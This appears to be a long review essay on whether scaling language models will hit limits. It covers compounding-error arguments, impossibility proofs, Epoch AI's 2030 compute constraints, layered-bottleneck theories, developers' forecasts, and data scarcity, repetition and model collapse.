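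Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the effect with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a transformer on the games of players rated up to 1000, and it reached about 1500 when it almost always chose its most probable move. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform them in the same way, which the team attributed to less diversity in the data. The first model surpassed every individual source because picking the most common answer removes mistakes that people make separately, but the gain is bounded because mistakes that most people share remain.

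A model can also predict accurately without learning the underlying law. Zahavy cites Vafa and colleagues (2025), who trained models on sequences such as planetary orbits. The models predicted the orbits well but did not recover Newton's law when the team adapted them to predict the forces involved. Because the training data were orbits rather than text, the warning applies to learning by prediction in general, including world models.

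A harder test is whether a model can discover truths that nobody has written down. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) starts from a theory of hallucination by Kalai and Vempala (2024). Under that theory's assumptions, discovery is impossible for any learning algorithm, because the data do not distinguish an unseen truth from countless unseen falsehoods. The paper then assumes that the data make a small frontier of conjectures more plausible than noise, without settling whether they are true. Discovery becomes possible there, along with false conjectures, and the paper bounds the ratio between the two. The impossibility therefore came from an assumption about the data, and it would have applied equally to a human who had only the same data.

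*The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) describes Zahavy's limit as still debated, because systems such as Co-Scientist have generated hypotheses and laboratory experiments have confirmed selected predictions from them. Zahavy himself notes that a system called Aristotle has produced verified solutions to open research questions in mathematics. Such systems add search, checking or reinforcement learning to text prediction, so they are good evidence that a system built on a language model can go beyond its training text, but weaker evidence that imitation alone can.

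*When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (2026) divides the jump into four steps and tests the first two, using problems whose stated constraints rule out a model's usual answer and allow only one other. Several models gave up the usual answer and found the correct one, which counts against the idea that models can only reproduce the most familiar pattern. The result doesn't settle the dispute with Zahavy, because the problems supplied the constraints and Einstein had to come up with his own.

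### The compounding-error argument

In talks in 2023, LeCun made another argument, based on the fact that language models write one token at a time, with each token depending on those before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. If these errors are independent and permanent, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer would be correct 37% of the time, the same rate as the 1,000-step task in the previous section, and a 5,000-token answer would be correct 0.7% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem.

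The calculation is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors aren't independent, because they concentrate in hard questions. Suppose 90% of questions carry no risk of error and 10% carry a risk of 1% per token. The average risk at the start of an answer is still 0.1% per token, but about 90% of 1,000-token answers are now correct.

Errors aren't always permanent either. Suppose a model goes off track with probability 0.1% per token but, once off track, recovers with probability 1% per token. As the answer gets longer, the chance that the model is on track levels off at 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 91%, instead of falling exponentially toward zero.

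Sutskever told Patel that a model in reinforcement learning may take hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts before producing a solution for grading. If each step had a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, meaning one the model can't recover from, an attempt of 100,000 steps would succeed less than once in 10^43 tries, and training would have no successes to reward. Either fatal errors are far rarer than that or models recover from many of their errors.

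However, models don't reliably recover from their mistakes. Sutskever described a programming assistant that, when told about a bug, apologises and introduces a second one, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Generating a longer answer doesn't help a model in such a loop.

Even with LeCun's assumptions, the formula gives a ceiling only if the error rate e has a minimum that scaling can't lower. An answer has an even chance of being correct at a length of about 0.69/e tokens, so cutting e from 0.1% to 0.01% raises that length from 690 tokens to 6,900. The floor on loss doesn't set such a minimum, because it measures how unpredictable writers are, and a model can choose different wording from the writer's without making a fatal error. The formula also applies to any process that takes many steps and can't correct itself, including the actions of a robot that learned from video,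 so it doesn't depend on text being the source of knowledge.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) offers proofs that some errors are inevitable. The first uses diagonalisation, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others.

Take any list of models that a computer program could generate, h0, h1, h2 and so on, and a list of all possible inputs, s0, s1, s2 and so on. Then define the correct answers so that the first model is wrong about the first input, the second model about the second input, and so on down the diagonal:

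| | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model h0 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model h1 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model h2 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| Correct answer | no | yes | no |

The proof fixes the list of models first, then chooses the correct answers so that every model, whatever its size or training, gets at least one wrong. These answers need not belong to any question a person would ask, and a program outside the list can compute all of them. Mohsin and colleagues acknowledge that the argument needs a ground truth defined outside the set of models. One mistake on a meaningless string of characters would satisfy the theorem, so the theorem does not show how often models err in use.

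Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model fails on infinitely many inputs, but their printed proof doesn't establish this. It pairs input number k with model number k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so each model still has only one guaranteed failure. Pairing successive inputs with models 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on easily fixes the proof, because every model then comes up infinitely often. The failures can still be rare. Among the first million inputs, the repaired scheme forces about 1,400 errors on model h0, or 0.14%, and the share keeps falling as the list grows.

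Another proof concerns a real problem, the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. If a language model always answered yes or no and was wrong in only finitely many cases, a programmer could add a table with the right answers for those cases, and the combination would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, a model that always answers yes or no must be wrong infinitely often. A model that sometimes replied "I don't know" would be incomplete, as Mohsin and colleagues point out, but it wouldn't have to state anything false.

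Both proofs apply to more than language models. Mohsin and colleagues say their diagonalisation results hold for any architecture or training procedure, and that the halting result covers all computable predictors. LeCun's world models would be subject to both, as would a human mind if a computer could in principle simulate it. Since people do science despite these limits, the proofs can't show that language models will fall short of people.

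The paper's statistical results have more to do with learning from text. A model of fixed size can't represent every possible set of answers, although a larger model can represent more of them. When facts have no pattern connecting them, the number of training examples required grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. A model can't deduce an obscure person's date of birth if the date isn't in its training data, however much computing power it has. This is a limit on learning from text, but a search tool can get around it when the date is available elsewhere.

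Mohsin and colleagues count five limits: hallucination, poor use of long contexts, degraded reasoning, fragile retrieval of documents, and poor alignment between text and images. They trace these to undecidable problems, insufficient samples and finite capacity, and suggest different remedies, such as retrieval for missing facts and changes to the attention mechanism for long contexts. Apart from the errors they prove inevitable, their account is closer to the layered view than to a single ceiling. The fifth limit is also a problem for LeCun and Zahavy, who both want models to learn from more than text, because Mohsin and colleagues report that in joint training on text and images, language dominates the learning signal and the visual side adapts too little.

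## The case for several bottlenecks

People who believe that scaling has several limits, as Mohsin and colleagues largely do, can mean two things. The limits may apply at once, so that the scarcest input sets the size of the largest possible training run, however plentiful the others are. Or they may come in turn, so that developers meet the next limit only after overcoming the present one. A forecaster can estimate simultaneous limits today and take the lowest, but successive limits are harder to forecast because existing systems may not have come near the next one.

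### Limits that apply at once

In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run a developer could carry out by 2030, given the likely supply of power, chips, data and time. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year and the largest runs had reached about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so six more years of the same growth would bring them to 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The researchers analyzed each constraint separately, projected how much of the input one developer could obtain, and converted that amount into FLOP.

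For power, they started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed up to 1,700 watts, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be 5,000 times as large. But the researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, 8-bit arithmetic to save another factor of two, and training runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts (GW).

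They compared this with the power one company might get. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity, which would grow to about 90 GW by 2030 at 15% a year. Uses other than AI would need about 60 GW of that. If the largest developer held a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have about 8 GW. Because these numbers are uncertain, the estimate ranged from 2 to 45 GW.

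The margin between 8 GW and 6 GW is small, and it depends heavily on the growth rate because AI gets only what other uses leave over. If growth is 12% instead of 15% and the other figures are unchanged, the same calculation leaves about 19 GW for AI and 5 GW for the largest run, which is less than the 6 GW required.

Getting round a shortage of power can also create a shortage of network capacity. A single campus would probably have only 1 to 5 GW, so a larger run would have to use several sites, which would need to exchange model updates after every batch of text. For a model with 16 trillion parameters, each exchange would take about five seconds through a single network switch of the time, limiting a 300-day run to 3 × 10^28 FLOP. Epoch AI expected developers to avoid this limit by installing more and faster switches, at modest cost compared with the chips.

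Chip production has several bottlenecks of its own. The 2 million H100s that Nvidia expected to ship in 2024 would use only about 5% of the relevant wafer capacity at TSMC, the company that makes them. The shortages were in advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and in high-bandwidth memory. The researchers expected chip output to grow by 30% to 100% a year. In their median projection, a developer could use the equivalent of 100 million H100s for one training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP. If TSMC overcame the packaging and memory shortages and used its most advanced wafers only for AI chips, wafer supply would become the limit, at 10^30 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP.

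For data, they relied on the Chinchilla finding that model size and training text should grow in equal proportion, which makes compute grow as the square of the data. Web text alone would allow a run of about 8 × 10^28 FLOP. Adding images, video and audio gave them the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. When squared, this 50-fold range in tokens becomes a roughly 3,000-fold range in compute, so data is the least certain of the four constraints. The last constraint, latency, is the minimum time a computer needs for calculations it must do one after another.

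| Constraint | Largest run possible by 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Latency | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would limit the size of a run first, followed by chips. But the estimated ranges for power, chips and data all start below 2 × 10^29 FLOP, so a severe enough shortage of any one of them would prevent such a run.

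The researchers thought power might be easier to expand than chip production, because the power industry is less concentrated. Builders can finish a gas plant in under two years, and by 2030 the cost of powering a training run would be about 40% of the cost of its chips. But more spending would add power plants faster than it would add transmission lines, which typically take about ten years, or grid connections, for which new plants in the United States had recently waited an average of five years.

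The constraints also affect one another. A developer short of power can train for longer, and a company that invests heavily in chips will usually invest in power as well, so Epoch AI modelled the inputs as partly correlated. Its study left out synthetic data, which might remove the limit on data. By a speculative estimate, using synthetic data would double the compute needed to train a model, so a developer short of text would need more chips and power.

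Hardware has since kept ahead of the fourfold trend, at least in capacity. At the rate Lee calculated in 2025 for Microsoft's Atlanta site, nine months of training would use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the 2030 figure, a gap that fourfold annual growth would close in just under three years. The calculation estimates what the site could do and does not describe a reported training run.

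The study covers only the inputs to a training method that stays much the same. The researchers expected the jump to 2 × 10^29 FLOP to bring advances as large as those between GPT-2 and GPT-4, but they based this on past experience and had no estimate of what such a model could do. LeCun could accept all four ranges and still call the approach a dead end. To disagree with him, someone who believes in several bottlenecks has to count the method among the things developers can change.

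### Limits that come in turn

Beren Millidge, who argued in 2025 that the data determine the scaling exponent, gave a broader account in August 2026. He argued that making a model larger improves it only if the objective, data, architecture, optimiser and infrastructure are all suitable, and that each of these once prevented scaling from working.

The objective is the quantity that training optimizes. Next-token prediction suits scaling because a model can lower its loss only by predicting better, and there is always more to predict. Other objectives lack this property. A network trained to label photographs can reach high accuracy while ignoring most of what is in them. In generative adversarial networks, one network produces images and a second is trained to detect the fakes, and training often breaks down when either becomes too much better than the other.

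The data must contain patterns at every level of rarity, so that a larger model always has more to learn. Earlier datasets were too small and narrow for this. Researchers typically trained models for 100 passes over MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, whereas a language model usually makes fewer than four passes over its text. A network can learn everything in data that is too simple, after which more size doesn't help, and it can learn little at any size from data that is mostly noise.

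Architecture limited scaling for a long time. As signals passed through many layers, they tended to grow or fade until training failed. Researchers solved this with residual connections, which carry a signal past a layer unchanged, and normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size. Simple optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters, also work badly on large transformers. Adam, which sets a separate step size for each parameter, made much larger runs practical.

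Infrastructure includes the chips and the software that coordinates them, and Millidge thinks it is now often the hardest requirement to meet. Mistakes that do little harm in small models can ruin large ones. For example, a bug may leak a little information about the token the model is supposed to predict. A small model can't use this information, but a large one learns to rely on it and then fails when it is absent.

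Millidge concludes that scaling works only when developers have met all five requirements, and that each becomes more demanding as models grow. This explains why researchers took so long to discover scaling, although anyone could have tried a bigger network. His account also combines the two forms of the layered view, because all five requirements apply at once but the one that limits progress has changed over time. His 2025 argument is compatible with this, since the data could determine how fast the loss falls once the other requirements are met.

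He presents the account as a practitioner's simplification and doesn't measure how much each requirement limited scaling. The history also favours optimism because it includes only obstacles that researchers have overcome. It would leave out any insurmountable obstacle, so it doesn't show that researchers will overcome the next one.

Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, provides a mathematical model in which both kinds of obstacle can occur. Jie Wang works at a law school and discloses that ChatGPT and Claude helped with the code, checks and presentation. In a simple version of the model, the thing to be learned consists of separate patterns, and missing a pattern adds its weight to the loss:

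loss = weight of patterns the architecture can never represent + weight of patterns it can represent but has not yet learned

More resources reduce only the second term. Suppose there are six patterns, with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15, 0.06 and 0.04. An architecture that can represent only the four heaviest will reduce the loss from 1.00 to 0.10, and scaling cannot reduce it further. An architecture that can represent all six will also have a loss of 0.10 after learning those four, but more training will reduce it to zero. When both losses are 0.10, we can't tell from the losses alone which architecture has reached its limit.

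Wang derives a "staircase conjecture" from this model. Under this conjecture, a change in structure makes new patterns available, scaling fills them in, and the next change in structure starts another step. Wang states the conjecture in one sentence and reports no test of it. A test would need experiments that change the structure while holding other things equal, and that measure what the network can newly represent. The experiments Wang cites give mixed support. Changing the architecture altered the scaling law's exponent in some of them, but only the constants in others.

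Han Qin (2026) proposes three layers in a fixed order, first the number of parameters, then the architecture and then modality. Each layer has a ceiling, and the way past it is the start of the next layer. Qin argues by analogy with number systems. Adding parameters is like extending the sequence of fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414, which approaches the square root of two but never reaches it. A new architecture corresponds to the irrational numbers, which fill the gaps but still lie on a single line, as language does. Images and sound correspond to the imaginary numbers, which add a second direction. Qin places the last ceiling at the physical limits of digital hardware, on which multimodality only simulates adding a second direction.

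Qin's self-published argument relies on an analogy and includes no measurements. Qin gives "Independent Researcher" as an affiliation in another paper, *Structural Trends in AI Development*. The analogy also has a problem, because fractions can come arbitrarily close to the square root of two. Taken literally, it implies that adding parameters could bring a model arbitrarily close to the goal, so in practice there would be no ceiling.

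The proposed order also seems to fit the record badly. In an earlier paper, Qin predicted that the next qualitative breakthrough would come from architecture rather than scale. But developers added images to their training data while still using transformers, and by 2024 images made up 10% to 40% of the data in multimodal training datasets, according to Epoch AI. Much of the progress since January 2025 has come from reinforcement learning and inference compute, which the three layers don't include.

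### Hopeful and pessimistic readings

People who believe in successive limits can still expect very different outcomes. Optimists expect developers to overcome each limit with enough effort, so that growth continues with interruptions. Pessimists expect each limit to be harder to overcome than the one before, or the last one to be impossible to overcome.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic is one developer who holds the hopeful view. In a 2026 interview that Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he described "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document he wrote in 2017. It listed seven things that matter: the amount of compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two techniques for numerical stability. "It's a hypothesis I still hold," he told Patel, adding that he had seen little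 evidence against it.

The list overlaps heavily with Millidge's, although Amodei uses it to argue that clever new methods matter little. He also described how broader training data removed one bottleneck. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly to other kinds of text. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a broad sample of web pages, and it began to do tasks it had never seen in that form, such as continuing a pattern in a list of house prices and sizes. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to broaden in the same way, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks.

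He called it a real puzzle that models need trillions of tokens while people learn from far fewer words, but said it probably doesn't matter. He gave a 90% chance that AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Most of his remaining doubt about the technology concerned tasks whose results are hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars.

Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, co-founded Anthropic and is now its chief science officer. In his Y Combinator talk *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI*, Kaplan (2025) said that what remains before human-level AI may be "relatively simple". He listed knowledge of the organisation a model works in, memory during long tasks, better judgement of work that has no clear right answer, and training on harder tasks and more modalities. In the worst case for progress, he said,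 nothing easier works and developers can keep building more complex tasks and training models on them.

Amodei and Kaplan both lead a company whose business depends on this outcome. In their account, further gains also require more and more training. Amodei cited other companies' published results, in which scores on mathematics contests rose in proportion to the logarithm of training time, so each equal gain required multiplying the training time by the same factor.

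A pessimist can accept the same curve and still conclude that developers will run out of money. According to Epoch AI in 2024, spending on training runs had been growing about 2.5-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 244 in six years. The cluster for a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for it, but noted that employers worldwide spend about $60 trillion a year on labour, so a system able to replace much of that labour could justify investing trillions.

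The disagreement about cost is therefore about whether each step earns enough to finance the next. Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from $100 million in 2023 to $9 billion or $10 billion in 2025. That is much faster than the spending growth Epoch AI measured. He added that this growth can't continue forever, because "the GDP is only so large". Kaplan suggested that later gains might be worth more than earlier ones, because a model that notices and corrects one more of its mistakes may complete tasks twice as long, even if its ability has improved only slightly. He presented this as a way of thinking about the question, not as a finding.

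The other kind of pessimist expects a limit that no budget can remove. Qin's last layer would be one if digital hardware has such a limit, but Qin doesn't estimate where it lies. Mohsin and colleagues make a more careful claim, dividing problems into those where scaling helps, those where its benefits level off and those where it can't help. On this type of view, scaling meets several bottlenecks before reaching a final ceiling.

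Researchers who are betting against today's language models disagree about which limit is final. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, reports that some think the structure of language models will never let them represent the world as people do, while others blame the way developers train them. Developers might be able to fix a training problem and keep the transformer architecture, but they would have to replace the architecture to fix a structural one.

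### Whether the view can be tested

A common-sense objection to the layered view is that it fits every possible result, which makes it useless for prediction. When a larger model disappoints, supporters can name a bottleneck and predict that progress will resume once developers remove it. If removing it doesn't help, they can name another one.

Kaplan came close to this position when the interviewer asked what evidence would convince him that the curve was changing. He said he would first suspect that "we've screwed up AI training in some way", perhaps because of the architecture, the numerical precision or an unnoticed bottleneck. His reason was that scaling had often seemed broken in the previous five years, and in every case he remembered, the cause was a mistake in training. This is a sensible rule for an engineer looking for a fault, but a forecast should specify what result would count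 against it, and Kaplan said only that it would take a lot to change his mind.

The same dispute appears in *Will scaling work*, a dialogue between an imagined believer and sceptic. The sceptic complains that people assume self-play or synthetic data will somehow make up for the shortage of text. The believer answers that if a shortage of data is the only objection, the method must be remarkably good. Both have a point, because a developer who lacks the data can't train the model, even though the shortage isn't a fault in the method.

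The number of limits also depends on how they are described. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) lists six bottlenecks from the research literature: the supply of data, the cost of training, limits of the current paradigm, diminishing returns in research, the lack of abstraction and physical experience, and deliberate slowdown by governments. It then proposes studying them all as gaps in "grounding", meaning a shortage of data and checks that carry verifiable information about the real world. That may fit the limits on data and physical experience, but a government's decision to slow development has little to do with grounding. A better way to count is to treat limits as one if a single change would relieve them all, and as separate if each needs its own.

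Counting bottlenecks by their remedies requires experiments, and Wang proposes three results that would help distinguish the causes of a wall. In the first, developers train the stalled system for longer and the loss starts falling again at its earlier rate. This would mean that the wall was temporary and the system was slow to learn patterns it could represent all along.

The second is that a different architecture, trained on matched data, reaches a lower loss or improves faster. This would suggest that the old architecture was at least part of the problem. Wang treats such a result only as a reason to look for a change in what the network can represent, because the new system may have done better for another reason, such as easier training.

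In the third case, several systems with different designs all approach the same loss. This would be the best evidence of the three for a single ceiling, because it would make it more likely that the remaining error comes from noise in the data or from how the task is defined. The systems would have to differ in relevant ways, since five versions of the transformer might share a weakness. Researchers would also have to follow the loss curves over a long range, because the dispute over Chinchilla's floor shows how much fitted estimates of a floor can vary.

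Such experiments are necessary because a missed milestone reveals little about its cause. In the scaling formula that Wang uses, loss = floor + C/x^α, where x is the amount of a resource, C is a constant and α is the exponent. Suppose that C is 1, α is 0.3 and a task becomes possible when the loss is within 0.1 of the floor. The model then needs about 2,150 units of the resource. Each of three changes would raise this to about 21,700:

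| Change | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| C doubles from 1 to 2 | More efficient training |
| The exponent falls from 0.30 to 0.23 | Different data or a different architecture |
| The floor rises by 0.05, with the same loss required | None by scaling the same system |

In all three cases, the model reaches the milestone only after using ten times the expected resources. An observer who sees only the delay can't tell whether the model needs better training or is getting closer to a real ceiling.

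Chinchilla was a successful test of a proposed bottleneck. Hoffmann and colleagues had identified the shortage of text and proposed a remedy before they saw the model beat Gopher, so a failure would have counted against them. Supporters of a single ceiling also need to make their predictions in advance, because they too can move their ceiling after a model passes it, as models passed the crossing point that Kaplan and colleagues estimated in 2020.

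Epoch AI's study meets part of this requirement, since it gives a date, an order and a range for each constraint. Its estimates would look badly wrong if a US developer trained a model with more than 2 × 10^30 FLOP by 2030 without the power supply growing much more than utilities had forecast, or if well-funded developers had spare power but couldn't get chips. If no one trained a model with 2 × 10^29 FLOP, that would be harder to interpret, because developers might have been able to but decided the model wasn't worth the price.

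## Whether the supply of text is a limit of its own

A developer who runs out of text can still build a larger model, but in the Chinchilla formula a larger model does not reduce the loss added by limited data. With 300 trillion tokens, about the size of the usable public stock on a leading estimate, the formula gives a loss of 1.760 for a model with 1 trillion parameters, 1.742 for one with 10 trillion and 1.733 for one with 100 trillion. Even unlimited parameters would bring the loss only to 1.726, which is 0.036 nats above the formula's floor.

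Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* expresses the same result in terms of compute. With text fixed at 300 trillion tokens, making the model larger can improve performance by at most about as much as a hundredfold increase in compute would if text were plentiful.

A shortage of text therefore needs its own remedy, which makes it a separate bottleneck. The formula also suggests that the shortage would limit scaling only late, since the data penalty would fall from Chinchilla's 0.16 nats to 0.036 at 300 trillion tokens. But Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of at most 500 billion tokens, so it may not hold at 600 times that amount.

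### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the world's stock of public text, and revised their figures in 2024. They started from the roughly 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that makes about 440 trillion tokens. Every input is uncertain, and the index could hold between 100 billion and 1.2 trillion pages. A simulation that allowed for this uncertainty gave a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

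Much of this text does not improve a model. Based on experiments with filters, Epoch AI assumed that developers could use 10% to 40% of it, and that training on it several times would have the same effect as having roughly three to five times as much text. Taking 20% and a factor of three gives just over 300 trillion tokens, Epoch AI's central estimate, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Only about 100 trillion of those tokens are distinct text. The rest account for repeated training, so adding the gains from repetition to the 300 trillion would count them twice.

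Training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and Meta had trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. The team combined this trend with a projection of future compute and expected models to use the whole stock in 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. A better estimate of the stock would not move the date very far. If demand keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it grows tenfold in about two years and eight months, enough to cover the whole range of the estimate, from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

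In the first version, the team projected that high-quality text would run out by 2024. The revision moved the date four years later. Carefully filtered web pages had turned out to train models better than curated collections of books and papers, which multiplied the estimated stock by five, and repeating text during training multiplied it by another two to five.

The date the stock runs out also depends on how far developers exceed the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For the same compute, raising that ratio 100-fold takes ten times as much text. Epoch AI calculated that a 100-fold increase would use up the stock by 2025 and a fivefold increase by 2027. In a September 2026 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, Han, wrote that frontier models use up to 100 times the usual ratio, but they cited no source. A training run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the upper estimate for Claude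 Opus 4, would need about 26 trillion tokens at the usual ratio and about 260 trillion, most of the stock, at 100 times that ratio.

Token counts for some open models of 2026 are well below Llama 3's count in 2024. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports 4.19 trillion tokens of general pretraining. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) describes a main training stage of four passes over about 570 billion distinct tokens. These are small models, so their counts are weak evidence of how much text the largest runs use.

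### Training on the same text again

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023), the usual source for the value of repeating text, reports results from training more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained on 178 billion tokens once, and another of the same size was trained on 44 billion tokens four times. The second model's final loss was only 0.5% higher, or about 0.01 nats. The Chinchilla formula predicts that training on the 44 billion tokens just once would have raised the loss by about 0.14 nats. Repetition therefore avoided more than nine-tenths of the increase in loss expected from having less text.

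The team found that a token loses about a fifteenth of its value each time the model reads it again. If U is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of extra passes, the corpus is worth

U × [1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−R/15))]

fresh tokens. Four passes are worth 3.7 times the corpus, 16 passes are worth 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Some of the team's own models got worse after many passes, which can't happen in this formula. The cause is overfitting, in which a model memorises its training text and becomes worse at predicting other text.

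Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how good a model trained on a fixed corpus could get with unlimited compute. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, both more passes over the text and more parameters eventually made the loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

Much of this was due to the training settings. Weight decay is a standard technique that pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, which discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With that change, the loss fell steadily as models grew, and a fitted curve levelled off at 3.43. The team then trained several models on the same text from different random starts and averaged their predictions, a method called ensembling. Ensembling may help because each model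 learns different patterns.

| Recipe for 200 million tokens | Best loss | Text the ordinary recipe would need to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary settings, with passes and size tuned | 3.75 | 200 million tokens |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.29 times as much |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited size, unlimited ensemble | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 5.17 times as much |

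Nobody can train an unlimited ensemble, but an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models gave the same improvement as training on 3.75 times as much text. The team also used eight models to train a single 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83% of the improvement without the need to run a large ensemble afterwards.

Kim and colleagues repeated the exercise with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found roughly the same advantage each time. If the advantage is a constant factor, it would delay a shortage but not prevent one. With demand growing 2.4-fold a year, a 5.17-fold advantage would be used up in less than two years.

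Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured the harm from overfitting directly. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion distinct tokens, for up to 16 passes. Then they added a fourth term to the Chinchilla formula, which in its simplest version is

overfitting penalty = P × R × N/U

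where N is the number of parameters and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the model doubles the penalty, and doubling the distinct text halves it. Repeated tokens still reduce the data penalty, so a developer should keep repeating only until the harm outweighs the benefit.

They tested this by using three formulas to estimate the best way to use 2 × 10^19 FLOP on 500 million distinct tokens, then training the model each formula specified. Their own formula used a more detailed version of the penalty.

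| Formula | Parameters | Passes | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as fresh text | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

The largest model with the fewest passes over the data performed best, although Muennighoff and colleagues had advised smaller models and more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had borrowed from Hoffmann's runs and that fitted the team's own runs poorly. Kaplan's 2020 advice to developers had also been wrong because of a detail of the fitting.

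The newer advice may also need correcting. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) argues that such recommendations are suboptimal because they hold training settings fixed across scales. Lovelace and colleagues themselves found that ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting constant by about 70%, so part of the penalty comes from the training settings rather than the text.

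It is also uncertain how well repetition works for much larger models. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Tian Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found that the value of repetition falls as models and corpora grow. At 20 tokens per parameter, the paper's fit implies that endless repetition can help at most as much as about four extra corpora of new text for a model with 600 million parameters, the largest trained in the study. Extrapolated to 70 billion parameters, the fit gives a limit of little more than half a corpus, whereas the 2023 formula gives 15 corpora at any size.

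That extrapolation is probably too pessimistic. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model of 2023, the same fit predicts that four passes would raise the loss by about 2%. Muennighoff and colleagues measured a quarter of that increase, though on different text.

Other experiments also disagree about when repeating text stops helping. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, overfit more than ordinary ones. *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that repeating Wikipedia text twice was only slightly worse than using the same amount of unique text, but heavier repetition was much worse, and the threshold varied between subjects. But *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) found that repeating carefully selected German text worked better than using new, randomly chosen text, even well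 beyond four passes. In that study, a model with 1 billion parameters gained more than twice as much from extra passes as one with 350 million, the opposite of what the overfitting results would suggest.

### Text written by models

Developers could also add text that models write. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. Hiring ten million people to write full time would cost hundreds of billions of dollars a year and yield about 70 trillion words.

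Model-written text could make the models trained on it worse. Shumailov and colleagues found that when successive models train on the output of earlier ones, each generation's text becomes more uniform and less realistic, which researchers call model collapse.

Chance alone can eliminate rare expressions when each model trains only on the previous model's output. Suppose one sentence in a corpus of a million contains a certain rare expression. A model learns every frequency perfectly and writes a million new sentences, which become the next model's entire training set. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the expression, in which case no later model can learn it. If this repeats, about 84% of such expressions will have vanished after ten generations.

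If developers keep the original corpus in every training set, each new model trains on the rare expression again, so the losses don't build up from one model to the next. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, among others, as evidence that mixing in human text limits the damage. Kim and colleagues call that paper the most optimistic work on the subject, but point out that its comparisons didn't hold compute or data equal.

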